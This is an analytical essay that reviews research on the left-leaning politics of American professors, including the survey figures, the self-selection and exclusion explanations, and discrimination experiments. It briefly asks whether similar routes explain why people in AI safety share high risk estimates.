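# Why professors lean left, and what that research says about who goes into AI safety

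## The political tilt of professors and four ways a group can come to agree

American professors are, as a group, well to the left of the American public. In the broadest recent surveys, more than half call themselves liberal (left of centre, in American usage) and roughly one in eight conservative. Social scientists have measured this tilt since the 1950s and still disagree about its cause. The best-known current explanation, from the sociologists Neil Gross and Ethan Fosse, is that academia's liberal reputation leads liberals to pursue academic careers and conservatives to look elsewhere. Other researchers emphasize bias in hiring, changes of mind on the job, or differences in ability and evidence. Many other occupations also gather people who agree with one another. To judge how much weight to give that agreement, an outsider needs to know how it came about. In AI safety, for example,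 many people arrive already believing that advanced AI is dangerous.

### Seventy years of counting

Paul Lazarsfeld and Wagner Thielens ran the first large survey in the spring of 1955 to study how McCarthyism, the anti-communist campaign of those years, affected academic freedom. They published it in 1958 as *The Academic Mind*. Their interviewers questioned 2,451 social scientists at 165 colleges (Tiede 2022, *Paul Lazarsfeld and the Limited Effect of McCarthyism on the Academic Mind*). Lazarsfeld and Thielens felt they could not ask directly about leftist views in that climate, so they used indirect questions, such as whether a college should dismiss a teacher who admitted to being a communist. Among the social scientists, 35 percent opposed dismissal, compared with 6 percent of the general public, and Democrats outnumbered Republicans by 47 percent to 16.

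That sample covered only social scientists. Everett Carll Ladd and Seymour Martin Lipset surveyed professors in all fields in 1969, for a book published in 1975. They found 46 percent on the left, 27 percent in the middle and 28 percent conservative, according to Harvard Magazine's *The Rise of Faculty Centrism* (2008).

Gross and Solon Simmons produced the survey that most later work starts from. They surveyed 1,417 full-time professors, including some at community colleges, and followed up with people who had not replied. Inside Higher Ed reported in 2007 that they found 44 percent liberal, 46 percent moderate and 9 percent conservative. The moderate share is so large because Gross and Simmons included professors who had placed themselves at "slightly liberal" or "slightly conservative" on a seven-point scale. They did this because both groups' answers on policy had much in common with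 those of the centre. If everyone to the left or right of the midpoint is counted instead, 62 percent were liberal and 20 percent conservative. So some of the apparent fall in conservatives, from 28 percent in 1969 to 9 percent, probably comes from counting the "slightly conservative" as moderates.

Repeated surveys are a better guide to the trend. The Higher Education Research Institute (HERI) at the University of California, Los Angeles, has asked professors the same question about their politics since 1989. About 45 percent chose "liberal" or "far left" through the 1990s. By 2013–14 the share was 60 percent, with 13 percent on the right, and it was still 60 percent in 2016–17. It fell to 56 percent in 2022–23, but too few institutions took part for HERI to weight the results, so the drop may not reflect a real change in professors' views.

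The later HERI figures appear in *How Politically Diverse Are University Faculty?* (Shaw and Siddiqi, 2026), a review of 24 studies for Heterodox Academy, a membership organisation that campaigns for open inquiry in higher education. The review reports ratios of liberal to conservative faculty from 2:1 to 82:1. The highest ratio comes from a 2022 survey of Harvard professors by the student newspaper. Rounding inflated that figure considerably, since the review's own table lists 82.5 percent liberal and 1.5 percent conservative, or about 56:1. Three years later the same newspaper found 63 percent liberal and 10 percent conservative. Only one of the 24 studies, a survey of Florida public colleges, found more conservatives than liberals. The state legislature had ordered that survey, and the faculty union told its members to ignore it.

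Shaw and Siddiqi rate the HERI surveys and a 2024 survey by the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech organisation, as the most rigorous. In these surveys, there are between 3.5 and 5 liberal professors for each conservative one. This is near the low end of the range, but still far from the balance among the public, only a quarter of whom call themselves liberal.

The tilt varies widely by field. In a 2025 survey of research universities that the review cites, 83 percent of humanities professors placed themselves on the left, compared with 68 percent of social scientists and 63 percent of those in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Economists lean left less than other social scientists. The tilt also varies by type of institution. Gross and Simmons found that 19 percent of community college professors were conservative, compared with under 4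 percent at liberal arts colleges. Most studies look at elite universities, and few cover religious or military colleges, which seem to lean left least. Still, the tilt extends beyond the humanities and the Ivy League. In *Do Faculty Affect Student Partisanship?*, Baum, Endara and Paulson (2026) matched salary records from 33 state flagships (each state's leading public university) to voter files. They found that the average faculty was 41 percent Democratic and 12 percent Republican, and that Republicans made up 15 percent or less of every field.

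### Why the ratios disagree

The ratio of Democrats to Republicans in one group of professors can vary greatly depending on how it is measured. Langbert and Stevens, in *Partisan registration of faculty in flagship colleges* (2021), looked up 12,372 professors at 116 leading colleges in the 30 states that record voters' party. Registered Democrats made up 48.4 percent and registered Republicans 5.7 percent, a ratio of 8.5:1. The ratio in the general population is 1.1:1, according to RealClearPublicAffairs' *Partisan Registration and Contributions of Faculty in Flagship Colleges* (2020). Langbert and Stevens also searched federal donation records and found 2,081 professors who had given to Democrats and 22 who had given only to Republicans, a ratio of 95:1, according to The College Fix's *Democratic professors outnumber Republican ones by 9 to 1 ratio*. Counted in dollars, the ratio was 22:1.

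All three figures can be correct, because each leaves out different people. The registration ratio leaves out the 46 percent of the sample who were registered with neither party or were not on a voter roll. The donor ratio leaves out about five in six professors, including a larger share of Republicans than of Democrats. The sample contained some 700 registered Republicans, so very few of them can have been among the 22. Baum and colleagues found a smaller gap at the flagships, where 40 percent of Democratic faculty and 27 percent of Republican faculty had donated to a campaign. That difference alone would turn their 3.4:1 ratio among faculty into about 5:1 among donors.

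Donation records can place people on a left-right scale, whereas party registration doesn't distinguish a centrist Democrat from a socialist one. The political scientist David Primo used scores based on donations in a 2026 study, commissioned by FIRE, of faculty at 55 leading universities. More than a quarter of them had given enough to receive a score. The average for faculty donors was -1.02, where negative numbers mean left. The Washington Examiner's *College faculty are 'only slightly less left-leaning' than Bernie Sanders* (2026) reported that Senator Sanders's score is -1.14. Reason's *New Study Finds Average College Professor 'Only Slightly Less Left'* reported that the writer John K. Wilson called the study worthless, objecting that it used an unrepresentative sample of faculty at an unrepresentative sample of colleges. Primo answers that surveys and voter rolls have the same weakness,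 and that if conservatives keep their donations down for fear of colleagues, that would be a finding too. His first point is fair, but the study's average still describes faculty donors rather than professors as a whole.

Surveys have problems too. Only 5.6 percent of the professors FIRE approached in 2024 replied. Gross and Simmons interviewed people who had ignored their questionnaire and found them slightly more conservative than those who had answered, so surveys may undercount conservatives. The labels professors choose for themselves also may not match the candidates they prefer. Business professors in the Gross and Simmons sample called themselves conservative a little more often than liberal, yet they preferred John Kerry to George W. Bush in 2004 by two to one.

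We need to explain why left-leaning professors outnumber right-leaning ones by perhaps four or five to one across the faculty as a whole, and by more at the leading colleges.

### Four routes and an accounting rule

In *Self-selection and "liberal" professions*, the philosopher Daniel Little uses marbles to show how a group drawn from a mixed population can become lopsided. Equal numbers of green and red marbles fall into two urns. The larger urn, on the right, ends up half green and half red, while the one on the left ends up 65 percent green. The green marbles may be able to steer toward the left urn. In a profession this is self-selection, where people with a certain trait choose the work more often than others do, before any employer chooses among them. A filter on the left urn's rim could also let green marbles in and bump red ones away, as happens when gatekeepers exclude people because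 of their views. Or red marbles may turn green once they are inside, as members of a profession may change their views after entry through colleagues, training, incentives or evidence.

Little gives only these three explanations, but red marbles might also enter as often as green ones and leave sooner. Dissenters may leave a profession because colleagues drive them out, which is exclusion at a later stage, or because they like it less than their colleagues do. Counting departures doesn't show which reason applies.

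A simple rule ties the routes together. Take a pool of people who could enter the profession, and follow one generation of them. For each step, divide the liberals' rate by the conservatives' rate. Then:

**odds in the profession = odds in the pool × application ratio × acceptance ratio × retention ratio**

"Odds" here means the number of liberals per conservative. The calculation leaves out moderates, though they matter. It also needs a final correction for people who switch sides, since each one adds to one group and subtracts from the other.

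Here is an invented case, with 10,000 liberals and 10,000 conservatives in the pool.

| Step | Liberals | Conservatives | Ratio at this step | Odds so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool | 10,000 | 10,000 | – | 1.0 |
| Apply (6% and 4%) | 600 | 400 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Win a post (25% and 20%) | 150 | 80 | 1.25 | 1.9 |
| Stay (80% and 60%) | 120 | 48 | 1.33 | 2.5 |
| Eight conservatives become liberal | 128 | 40 | – | 3.2 |

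No step has a ratio above 1.5, and the difference in applications is only two people in a hundred, yet the profession ends up with more than three liberals for each conservative. The eight converts affect the ratio disproportionately because the group they leave is small. An academic career also has more steps than this: graduate school, the doctorate, the first job, and tenure. Six steps with a ratio of 1.4 each, starting from the general population's 1.1:1, would produce about 8.3:1, close to what Langbert and Stevens found. This calculation isn't evidence that careers work this way, but it shows that a steep ratio need not have a single strong cause.

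The rule only keeps track of the odds, and it can mislead in two ways. First, the opening odds depend on which pool an analyst chooses. If the pool is people with doctorates, those odds already reflect every earlier decision, including who went to graduate school. Second, the steps influence each other. A conservative student who expects rejection may never apply, which lowers the conservative application rate even though exclusion, or the fear of it, was the cause. Much of the argument between Gross and his critics is about how to interpret that application ratio.

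With good records, researchers can distinguish some of the four ways a group can come to agree. In *Politics of the professoriate*, Chin, Ortega and colleagues (2025) tracked all the faculty of one state's public universities, about 17,000 people at a time, from 2014 to 2024. Among those registered to vote, the Democratic share fell by 6.8 percentage points and the Republican share by 4, while the unaffiliated share rose by 10.6. The trend within the same individuals was less than half the size of the overall trend, so most of the change came from who entered and who stayed, not from professors re-registering. The shift is hard to read as a move to the right, since unaffiliated professors who voted in primaries tended to choose the Democratic one. Chin and colleagues could not tell whether universities had recruited differently, candidates had chosen differently, or some professors had become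 wary of putting a party on record.

### The same question about AI safety

AI safety is the research and policy field that works to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems, including loss of human control over them. Technical researchers test what AI models can do, study their inner workings, or look for training methods that make models act as people intend. Others in the field work on company rules, laws and international agreements. Employers in the field include AI companies, universities, government institutes and non-profit organisations.

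People in and around AI safety often express their worry as a risk estimate, or p(doom), which is the probability they give to AI causing human extinction or a similarly severe disaster. They do not always say which outcome or period they mean, and a ten percent chance of extinction within this century is a different belief from a ten percent chance of any permanent loss of human control, at any date. Comparing these estimates with professors' politics also requires care, because calling oneself a liberal is partly a statement of values, while a risk estimate is a prediction that events can support or refute.

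All four routes could operate in AI safety. Worried people may apply more often than unworried ones, employers and funders may prefer them, the work itself may raise or lower people's estimates of the danger, and those who stop believing in the danger may leave. The accounting rule holds for worried and unworried people as it does for liberals and conservatives, so a high average estimate among the field's members could have very different causes, such as members coming to fear AI through the work or taking up the work because they already feared AI.

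## The case for self-selection through a job's reputation

Gross and Fosse think the application ratio matters most. They reached this view after testing the older explanations, which left more than half of the political gap unexplained.

### What the older explanations cover

For half a century, social scientists had attributed professors' liberalism to their long schooling, their pay, their religion or their way of life. *Why are professors liberal?* (Gross and Fosse, 2012) compared these explanations using the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running national survey of American adults. Respondents place themselves on a seven-point scale from extremely liberal to extremely conservative. Gross and Fosse pooled the answers from 1974 to 2008, which gave them 326 professors to compare with the other respondents.

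Only 8 percent of the professors in this sample were physical or biological scientists, although faculty surveys suggest the share should be 20 percent. The professors' politics still match those in Gross and Simmons's specialised survey almost exactly. For 2000–2008, 43 percent called themselves liberal or extremely liberal and 9 percent conservative or extremely conservative, compared with 44 and 9 percent in the specialised survey. Over the whole period the professors averaged 4.45 on a scale where 4 is the midpoint and higher numbers are more liberal, so they stood out mainly by comparison with other Americans. They also stood out more on social questions than on economic ones, where Gross and Fosse found no gap. The economic result is doubtful, because 44 percent of the professors had no recorded answer to a key question about government efforts to reduce income differences. When Gross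 and Simmons asked that question in the same words, professors were 17.8 points more likely than the public to give the liberal answer.

To divide up the gap, Gross and Fosse used a decomposition, a statistical method that splits the gap between two groups' averages into a part due to measured differences between them and an unexplained part. Labour economists developed this version, the Blinder–Oaxaca decomposition, and it suits questions such as why men earn more than women, as Sen (2010) explains in *why academics are so liberal*. The analyst fits an equation to each group that predicts a person's politics from traits such as religion and education. In the standard form, with p for professors and o for other Americans:

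**Ȳₚ − Ȳₒ = Σ bₒ(X̄ₚ − X̄ₒ) + [(aₚ − aₒ) + Σ X̄ₚ(bₚ − bₒ)]**

Here Ȳ is a group's average on the political scale, and X̄ is its average on one trait. The slope b is the difference in politics that goes with one more unit of the trait, a is the group's predicted score when every trait is zero, and Σ adds up the terms for all the traits. The sum before the square brackets is the explained part, which is how far left other Americans would move if they had professors' traits but kept their own slopes. Everything inside the brackets is unexplained.

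Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90 percent of professors and 10 percent of non-professors hold an advanced degree, and that non-professors with such a degree are 0.3 points more liberal than those without one. The 80-point difference in degree holding then explains 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 points of the political gap between professors and non-professors. If the whole gap were 1.2 points, that would be a fifth of it.

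Four traits accounted for 43 percent of the political gap between professors and other people, according to a January 2010 Inside Higher Ed article on the working paper. Professors more often hold advanced degrees, more often have a mismatch between their education and income, and are more tolerant of controversial ideas. They are also more likely to be Jewish, to have no religion, or to belong to a Protestant church that is not theologically conservative. An urban upbringing and having fewer children made a smaller difference. The mismatch between education and income fits the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's idea that intellectuals have high cultural standing but only moderate wealth. People in that position have less reason to defend the economic order, and they may take up unconventional views to set themselves apart from the business classes.

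The measured traits explain part of the gap only in a narrow sense. Most professors need an advanced degree to get the job, so pointing to their degrees leaves open why people with advanced degrees lean left. Tolerance for controversial ideas may be a part of liberalism more than a cause of it, and professors could become more tolerant on the job. Sen adds that some unmeasured factor might cause both the traits and the politics. The other 57 percent of the gap includes every influence the survey missed, such as exclusion and changes of view after people become professors, so it can't be taken as a measure of typecasting. Gross and Fosse say the theory they built on these results was "not directly testable with our data".

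### Typecasting, from nurses to professors

Gross and Fosse's theory of occupational typecasting draws on research into how jobs become associated with one sex. Fewer than 6 percent of American nurses were men at the time, according to a press report quoted by Econlib. Gross thought the main reason was that most people consider nursing a woman's career, though he allowed that discrimination against men may play some part. If few boys picture themselves as nurses, few will apply, and even a hospital that hires fairly will hire mostly women. Gross and Fosse extend this reasoning to politics, arguing that a job's public reputation as fit for one kind of person influences who aspires to it.

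They argue that for people whose politics are an important part of who they are, being a liberal or a conservative limits which careers come to mind at all. They don't assume that students compare every career with their political philosophy, and they doubt that most young people even know the full range of options. Most committed conservatives would never consider becoming professors, just as most committed liberals would never consider becoming police officers. Liberals who do consider becoming professors then work toward the advanced degrees that academic jobs require. Mitchell Stevens, an education professor who reviewed the research, found the theory promising because choosing an occupation is part of forming an identity, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Education. He noted that people who think of themselves as free spirits may tend bar despite having a good degree rather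 than work in an office.

Gross and Fosse apply the same reasoning to disciplines. Over the twentieth century, sociologists increasingly defined their field as the study of race, class and gender inequality, which especially concerns liberals. So sociology should attract a more liberal set of applicants than mechanical engineering does. Gross and Fosse also expect the few conservatives who get into sociology to find it unwelcoming, which would affect who stays as well as who applies. Michèle Lamont, a Harvard professor who studies how academics judge one another, thought the theory fitted literature and sociology better than business or economics.

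### Where the reputation came from and what keeps it going

Gross's 2013 book, *Why Are Professors Liberal and Why Do Conservatives Care?*, treats 1915 as a decisive moment, according to a review by Crystal Bartolovich, an English professor, in the American Association of University Professors' (AAUP) *Small Fish, Big Pond*. Professors founded the AAUP that year, and the accompanying debate over academic freedom showed the public that at least a few professors held views that might need protecting. Later controversies reinforced that impression, including McCarthyism, which made prominent targets of both professors and actors. Gross describes what followed as largely "endogenous reproduction based on patterns initially set during the Progressive era", the reform period of the early twentieth century. In other words, liberal professors give academia a liberal reputation, which attracts liberal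 students who eventually replace them.

Conservative politicians' attacks on academia have helped spread its liberal reputation, perhaps among conservatives who might otherwise have joined it. Gross told Inside Higher Ed in 2011 that a populist movement needs elites to attack, and that conservatives have attacked cultural elites since the days of the writer William F. Buckley Jr. because they have a hard time attacking economic ones.

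This loop can sustain the tilt by itself only if reputation strongly affects who applies. Suppose professors are three to one liberal and the pool of candidates is evenly split. If the profession's reputation makes liberals only twice as likely as conservatives to apply, and nothing else intervenes, the next generation of professors will be two to one. The reputation will then weaken, and the tilt will shrink with each round of replacement. The tilt holds steady only if a three-to-one reputation makes liberals three times as likely to apply. So an accident of 1915 can account for the present faculty only if young people respond very strongly to reputation, or if something else keeps adding to the tilt, such as political attacks, a pool that already leans left, or some exclusion of conservatives. In HERI's surveys, the tilt has grown since the 1990s.

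Bartolovich objects to the comparison with sex and race on other grounds. Scholars of workplace segregation rarely treat it as accidental or self-contained, and usually ask who gains from it, such as employers who can keep wages low in certain jobs. People also choose their politics in a way they don't choose their sex or race. Her own explanation is that corporate elites find a slightly liberal university useful because its graduates learn to think critically without threatening the economic system. She gives little direct evidence for that, but her doubts about the analogy are reasonable. Gross himself leaves room for discrimination in nursing, so the nursing case can't show that typecasting is enough on its own.

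### Following students into graduate school

Better evidence came from Add Health, a study set up to follow the health of some 90,000 American adolescents from the mid-1990s. Its researchers also asked about politics and education. Participants answered one round of questions at ages 18 to 26 and another at 24 to 32. Fosse, Gross and the sociologist Jeremy Freese used the answers to check whether people's politics around the end of college predicted who later went to graduate school. They released their analysis in March 2011, and it later became a chapter in Gross and Simmons's *Professors and their politics* (2014).

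Inside Higher Ed reported that 35 percent of the whole pool called themselves liberal or very liberal and 23 percent conservative. Among those seeking doctorates, the shares were 49 and 18 percent. That makes 1.5 liberals per conservative in the pool and 2.7 among the doctoral students, so a liberal in the pool was about 1.8 times as likely as a conservative to be seeking a doctorate. The estimate is fairly loose because the study had about 550 doctoral students, according to Peter Wood in *Unnatural Selection*, so only about a hundred were conservative. With a sample that small, chance alone could put the true number of liberals per conservative among doctoral students between about 2.2 and 3.4.

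Fosse and his colleagues limited the pool to Americans with a bachelor's degree, since people without one could not go to graduate school. The factor of 1.8 therefore covers only the step from finishing college to seeking a doctorate, and the 1.5 already includes the effect of any earlier influences.

The table compares these figures with others. The general public's shares come from Richard Posner, a judge and legal scholar whose argument appears in TaxProf Blog's *Becker & Posner Debate "The Liberal Skew in Higher Education"*. The professors' shares come from Gross and Simmons's survey, which Harvard Magazine broke down by age.

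| Group | Liberal (%) | Conservative (%) | Liberals per conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| General public, from opinion polls | 18 | 33 | 0.5 |
| Add Health pool with bachelor's degrees | 35 | 23 | 1.5 |
| Add Health, seeking doctorates | 49 | 18 | 2.7 |
| Professors aged 26–35 | 32.5 | 7.5 | 4.3 |
| All professors, "slightly" counted as moderate | 44 | 9 | 4.9 |
| All professors, "slightly" counted as left or right | 62 | 20 | 3.1 |

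The surveys of doctoral students and professors used different scales and covered different generations, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Taken at face value, they show the odds rising by a further factor of 1.8 between doctoral study and the professoriate as a whole, as much as at the step that Fosse and his colleagues measured. Counting professors who called themselves "slightly" liberal or conservative as left or right lowers the factor to about 1.1. Comparing the doctoral students with professors aged 26 to 35 partly addresses the generational difference and gives 1.6, but the scales still don't match, since 60 percent of those young professors counted as moderate, compared with about a third of the doctoral students.

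This uncertainty affects one of the main arguments in Gross's book. He reasons that bias in hiring can't be important because only 18 percent of graduate students are conservative. Hiring at random from those students would produce a left-leaning faculty, but not necessarily one as left-leaning as the present faculty. The remaining difference could be close to nothing or as large as the effect of choosing graduate school. Some evidence suggests that sorting also happens after the doctorate. The economist Dan Klein, quoted by Econlib, found that Republican members of scholarly associations were significantly more likely to have ended up outside academia. In anthropology and sociology, 43 percent of them had. Klein's figures don't show whether they left by choice.

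Changes of view during graduate school seem to have mattered less. According to the passages Wood quotes from the study, 36 percent of the doctoral students became more liberal and 23 percent became more conservative. Many people who never went to graduate school also moved left, and doctoral students were slightly more likely to have moved right than people who stopped at a bachelor's degree.

Fosse and his colleagues also looked for traits that might explain why liberals were more likely to seek doctorates. Materialism hardly predicted doctoral study. People who had married early were, unexpectedly, 3.7 percentage points more likely to pursue a doctorate, but the difference was not statistically significant. The importance of religious faith to a person made no difference. Religion was among the strongest predictors in the GSS results, but there Gross and Fosse compared professors with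 all other Americans, whereas the Add Health analysis compared college graduates with one another, so religion may matter at some other step. An interest in abstract ideas was a major predictor of going to graduate school. Accounting for school grades and vocabulary scores reduced the effect of being liberal, so ability may explain part of it.

### "Left Pipeline" and the part played by tastes

Matthew Woessner, a Republican, and his wife April Kelly-Woessner, a Democrat, are political scientists who had already proposed a different kind of self-selection. "Left Pipeline: Why Conservatives Don't Get Doctorates" analysed a 2004 HERI survey of 15,569 college seniors, as Wilson (2008) reported in *Conservatives Just Aren't Into Academe, Study Finds*. In the AAUP's *Rethinking the Plight of Conservatives in Higher Education*, Woessner recalls that he expected to find that conservatives had a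 worse time at college or failed to connect with liberal professors. He found that liberal and conservative students had very similar grades and were about equally satisfied with college overall. Liberals had more contact with professors outside class and did more research with them, but the difference was too small to explain why so many more of them wanted doctorates. As first-year students, liberals were already more interested in getting a doctorate.

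The couple concluded that liberal students' priorities suit an academic career better than conservatives' do. Liberals cared more about creativity, writing original work and contributing to scientific theory, and they outnumbered conservatives two to one in the humanities and social sciences. Conservatives cared more about achievement, order, a comfortable salary and raising a family, and they preferred majors such as business and criminal justice that lead straight to a job. Maranto and Woessner argue in *Diversifying the Academy* (2012) that the four to six years a doctorate takes are a serious drawback for someone who wants to settle down early.

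These tastes would keep conservatives away from academia even if they didn't know how professors vote. If this explanation is right, universities could attract more conservatives with money and family benefits. Woessner and Kelly-Woessner recommended subsidised housing and health insurance for graduate students, and family-friendly policies for professors. If typecasting is the main cause, such measures would do little until academia's reputation changed. But Woessner cautions that the tastes they measured leave much of the ideological gap unexplained.

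### Telling tastes from reputation

If low pay puts conservatives off academia, they should be much better represented in fields that pay well. The legal scholar Ilya Somin pointed out in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Self-Selection and Ideological Imbalances in Academia* that law professors routinely earn six-figure salaries and yet lean left about as heavily as other academics. That counts against pay as a major cause, though law professors could often earn still more practicing law. Survey evidence also suggests that pay matters little. Besides the weak result for materialism in Add Health, Gross and Fosse found that the importance people attach to a high income did nothing meaningful to explain the gap. They also note that in HERI's own data, the averages for liberals and conservatives were only a tenth of a point apart on a four-point scale of wanting to be well off. Moderates scored highest,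 yet they make up 46 percent of professors on Gross and Simmons's count, or about 18 percent if only the exact midpoint of the political scale counts as moderate.

The evidence on family is more mixed. In the Woessners' analysis, students who cared more about raising a family were less interested in a doctorate. Somin suspects that this reflects religion. The most family-minded conservatives may also be the most devout and so the most alienated from academic opinion, in which case academia's reputation would still help explain their lack of interest. He adds that professors control their schedules and can do much of their work at home, so people who want families ought to find the job attractive. Maranto and Woessner partly agree, since they recommend academic life to young conservatives for those reasons. They also think such students might be surprised to learn that the typical professor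 earned $78,000 in 2009. If conservatives avoid academia because they misjudge its pay and hours, its reputation is still deterring them, but for reasons unrelated to politics.

Libertarians would be a useful test of the tastes account. They reject much of the left's economic programme, but Somin suspects they are about as interested in research and ideas as liberals are. If so, the account implies that they should be well represented among professors, but he says they are almost as scarce as conservatives. He had no survey of their tastes, so this is only suggestive.

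The evidence about the nature of the work fits an explanation based on tastes better than one based on reputation. The Woessners found that liberals were more drawn to original writing and to theory, and in Add Health an interest in abstract ideas strongly predicted doctoral study. Such interests could also help explain why even physicists and geologists lean left, although their subjects seldom touch on party politics. Gross and Fosse can reply that academia as a whole has a liberal reputation. Both explanations also fit the finding that the gap in ambition exists when students arrive at college, because eighteen-year-olds already have their tastes and may have heard what professors are like.

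In practice the two can be hard to separate. As a sophomore, Woessner took an introductory sociology course from an avowed Marxist. She listened to his defence of Ronald Reagan's economic policies and took it seriously, but he decided that sociology was an ideological minefield and never took another course in it. A survey might record him as preferring political science. Conservative students were less satisfied than others with their humanities and social science courses, and he thinks many of them make similar snap judgements. Ashley Thorne objects in *Typecasting* that stereotypes exist for a reason. She argues that professors' tolerance, religious views, and mix of high education and modest income go naturally with liberal politics, so academia's reputation may simply describe the kind of person the job suits.

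To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to ask students how liberal they think professors are, then test whether that belief predicts who wants a doctorate among students with the same tastes and grades. Gross and Fosse regard the Woessners' findings as broadly consistent with their own theory, and both explanations could be true. The tests so far provide stronger evidence against money as an explanation than against intellectual interests. They support typecasting mainly by elimination, since being liberal still predicts doctoral study after controlling for several other traits.

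Wood, the president of the National Association of Scholars, a group critical of liberal bias in universities, accepts that self-selection is the main way the faculty stays liberal, but he thinks this explains little. He compares it to explaining a queue outside a cinema by saying that the people in it want to see the film. He argues that the most effective way to keep a group out is to make sure few of its members want to come in. Gross replied to critics of this kind in 2011, when he also had a field experiment that found no significant bias among graduate directors. He agreed that some conservatives may find academia "unwelcoming", but told Inside Higher Ed that this "is still a self-selection story, as opposed to an exclusion story". He is right that these students turn away before anyone has rejected them, but exclusion could still be part of the cause if their fear of rejection is well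 founded.

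## The case for exclusion

Researchers and campaigners who blame exclusion think that conservative students have good reason to fear rejection. In surveys, many academics say they would hold conservative views against a job candidate or an author. Conservative professors say they hide their politics, which leaves conservative students with few visible role models. If this account is right, exclusion directly lowers conservatives' acceptance and retention rates. It also lowers their application rate, because able conservatives notice these conditions and choose other careers.

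### What academics say they would do

In 2011 the psychologist Jonathan Haidt asked an audience of more than 1,000 at the annual meeting of the Society for Personality and Social Psychology to raise their hands if they were conservative, and three people did. Inbar and Lammers (2012) followed this up in *Political Diversity in Social and Personality Psychology* by inviting all 1,939 members of the society's mailing list to take two surveys. The second, on discrimination, drew 292 replies, or about 15 percent. It asked whether respondents would be inclined to vote for the more liberal of two equally qualified candidates for the same opening, on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("very much"), where 4 meant "somewhat".

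On that question, 37.5 percent chose 4 or higher, and 44.1 percent thought their colleagues would lean that way. The average answer was 2.9, so the typical respondent admitted to a slight inclination at most. More liberal respondents were more willing to discriminate. Yoel Inbar said the questions "were so blatant that I thought we'd get a much lower rate", according to Thorne in *Study Finds Conservative Professors Are Justified in Fears of Discrimination*. Inbar and Joris Lammers are both on the left, so they had no obvious political motive for finding bias against conservatives.

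Inbar and Lammers asked only about bias against conservatives, however, so a reviewer who dislikes any political slant in a paper would have looked biased. They answer that a general dislike of politics should not be stronger among liberals, whereas these objections were. Also, about a quarter of the respondents were graduate students, who seldom have a vote on hiring.

Peters, Honeycutt and colleagues (2020), in *Ideological diversity, hostility, and discrimination in philosophy*, asked about bias in both directions. They recruited 1,069 of the 10,896 members of an international mailing list and kept 794 after applying exclusion rules they had set in advance. They asked how often respondents would be inclined to choose the more left-leaning, or the more right-leaning, of two equally qualified job candidates. Respondents answered on a five-point scale from "never" to "all the time", with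 "occasionally" in the middle.

The table shows the percentage of respondents who chose the middle of the scale or higher. The philosophers' scale measured how often and the psychologists' scale measured how much, so the psychologists' column isn't directly comparable with the other two.

| Decision | Psychologists, against conservatives | Left-leaning philosophers, against the right | Right-leaning philosophers, against the left |
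|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing a paper | 18.6 | 32 | 20 |
| Reviewing a grant application | 23.8 | 42 | 23 |
| Inviting a symposium speaker | 14.0 | 38 | 12 |
| Hiring | 37.5 | 56 | 46 |

Right-leaning philosophers were nearly as willing to discriminate in hiring as left-leaning ones. But 75 percent of the sample leaned left and 14 percent leaned right. Out of every 100 philosophers, about 42 leaned left and would at least occasionally favour the more left-leaning candidate, while six or seven leaned right and would at least occasionally favour the more right-leaning one. Even if both sides were equally prejudiced, a right-leaning candidate would face many more hostile voters than a left-leaning one.

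Two-thirds of these philosophers lived in Europe and 38 percent were graduate students, so their answers are weak evidence about American hiring committees. Peters and colleagues also describe George Yancey's earlier survey of 160 American philosophers, which found a milder bias. Yancey asked how an applicant's party would affect support for hiring them, on a scale from 1 ("greatly damage") to 7 ("greatly enhance"). Republicans averaged 3.7 and Democrats 4.2.

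People may understate their bias when asked about it directly. The political scientist Eric Kaufmann tried to get around this with a list experiment in a 2021 report, which FIRE's *Canaries in the coal mine* summarises. Half the sample sees three statements and says only how many apply. The other half sees the same three plus a sensitive one, here about political discrimination. Nobody reveals which statements they counted, but the difference between the two averages gives the share who counted the sensitive one. If the averages were 1.3 and 1.7, for example, the share would be 40 percent.

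That was Kaufmann's estimate of how many American faculty would discriminate against a Trump supporter, almost twice the share who admitted it. Among doctoral students the two figures were nearly the same, at 35 and 33 percent, which suggests they saw little need to hide it. Faculty were much less hostile to the label "conservative" when asked directly about hiring. Fourteen percent of faculty on the left said they would discriminate against a conservative candidate, while 17 percent of those on the right and 16 percent of centrists said they would discriminate against a left-wing one. FIRE's article gives no sample sizes or response rates for these figures. List experiments need large samples because the estimate is a difference between two averages and carries the random error of both.

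People still cite the 40 percent figure. Turley (2026), in *The New McCarthyism*, presented it in August as the result of "a new survey". The College Fix's *40% won't hire Trump voters* attributes it to a report from the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank. The figure is so close to Kaufmann's 2021 estimate that it is probably the same result, not independent confirmation.

Wisconsin Public Radio's *70% of UW-Madison Faculty Are Liberal, Survey Finds* (2026) describes the most recent of these surveys, which the political scientist Alexander Tahk sent to all 2,388 tenured and tenure-track faculty at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. About 27 percent replied. Tahk randomly showed each respondent either a conservative or a liberal statement by an imaginary job candidate and asked whether it would affect their support for hiring that person. Nobody saw both statements, so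 respondents could not adjust one answer to match the other.

The largest difference was over immigration. Of the faculty who read a candidate's statement that the country should "strictly limit immigration and deport those who are here illegally", 45 percent said they would be less likely to support the candidate, compared with 7 percent for a candidate who wanted to let such immigrants stay and become citizens. On abortion, the figures were 29 percent for a candidate who wanted it "illegal in most cases" and 3 percent for one who supported it on demand, according to The College Fix's *Nearly half UW-Madison faculty ‘less likely’ to hire conservative applicants*. On both issues, most faculty said the statement would make no difference.

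Tahk directs the university's Thompson Center, which the state legislature created in 2017. The writer John K. Wilson argued that left-wing faculty might shun a survey from a centre that Republican politicians founded and named after a Republican governor. Tahk replied that if the far left stayed away, the survey probably missed the people most willing to penalise conservatives, and so understated the gap. His reply is sound, but the survey's wording raises another problem, because some respondents may have worried about how a candidate who favours deportation would treat immigrant students. The survey also tested something different from Inbar and Lammers's, which asked about a candidate known to be conservative. Tahk asked about one who had voiced a particular opinion, which most candidates could keep to themselves.

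### Judgement or prejudice

Some philosophers defended their reluctance as a judgement of quality. One respondent, quoted in The College Fix's *In papers, grants and hiring, conservatives face discrimination in philosophy departments*, compared rejecting conservative positions to biologists' "bias against Creationists". Another said that people who accept many conservative ideas "tend to be bad philosophers".

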